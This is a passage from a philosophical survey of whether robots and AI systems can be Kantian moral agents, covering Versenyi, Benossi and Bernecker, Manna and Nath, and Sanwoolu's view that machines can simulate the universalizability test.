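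White goes further and argues that Kantian ethics may *require* people to create such machines. White takes this argument from Laszlo Versenyi, who wrote in 1974 that it does not matter what kind of body a moral agent has. Versenyi argued that if people could build moral robots and chose not to, they would be neglecting a natural gift, and nobody can will such neglect as a universal law. But the duty to develop one's talents is imperfect, so someone who develops a different talent, such as playing the cello, has not violated it.

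Versenyi also saw that a perfectly safe robot would need almost unlimited knowledge of what benefits or harms people in the long run, which he thought impossible even in theory. He therefore proposed making robots identical to human beings in structure and programming. A robot like that might share enough human needs to test its own maxims as a person does, but it would be no more reliable than a person.

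Benossi and Bernecker deny that robots could be Kantian agents. A robot does not have what Kant calls a holy will, which automatically agrees with the moral law, because its rules can conflict. For example, a self-driving car may have one rule to protect human life and another to keep its passengers comfortable. A robot also lacks a will like ours, because it cannot make the moral law binding on itself and does not have feelings such as conscience and self-respect, through which the law affects people.

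Benossi and Bernecker add that we may prevent robots from becoming moral persons, since we can both imagine and will a world where everyone does so. The "we" in this argument refers to humans. If robots could become persons, an agent who did not know whether they would be a robot might be unable to will that world. Benossi and Bernecker can reply only that robots cannot become persons, so the universal law test adds little to their case.

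Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that a machine cannot choose to do otherwise, so it can act in accordance with duty but never *from* duty, like the grocer who charges fair prices only to keep customers. Its ends come from programmers, who aim at the happiness of users. Manna and Nath would settle for a "utility-based Kantian ethical performer", which sounds odd because Kant refused to base duty on happiness.

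Sanwoolu agrees that machines are not moral agents in Kant's sense, but argues that they can still follow his test. A child who tells the truth only because a parent forbids lying still does what morality requires, without understanding why. Brian Talbot and colleagues had argued that rules of duty cannot apply to machines, because such rules presuppose a moral agent. Sanwoolu replies that we can treat a machine as morally constrained without holding it accountable. The machine only has to simulate forming maxims and testing whether they are universalizable, and nobody needs to praise or blame it. This also avoids Tonkens's dilemma, because engineers no longer have to build a free agent.

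Sanwoolu's argument works well for contradictions in conception. A machine doesn't need to want a loan to work out whether a false promise would still secure one if everyone made such promises, because that depends on lenders. Contradictions in the will are harder, because the machine has to know which ends an agent must have. In Sanwoolu's example, Gemini objected to Harry's maxim of using whatever appliances he had because resources would run out if everyone did so. Sanwoolu considers this too much like reasoning from consequences, and says a Kantian would object that Harry cannot will such a world, since he would often need those resources himself. The contradiction exists only in Harry's will, because Gemini does not need resources to bake bread, and a machine can find it only if someone has supplied information about what people like Harry need.
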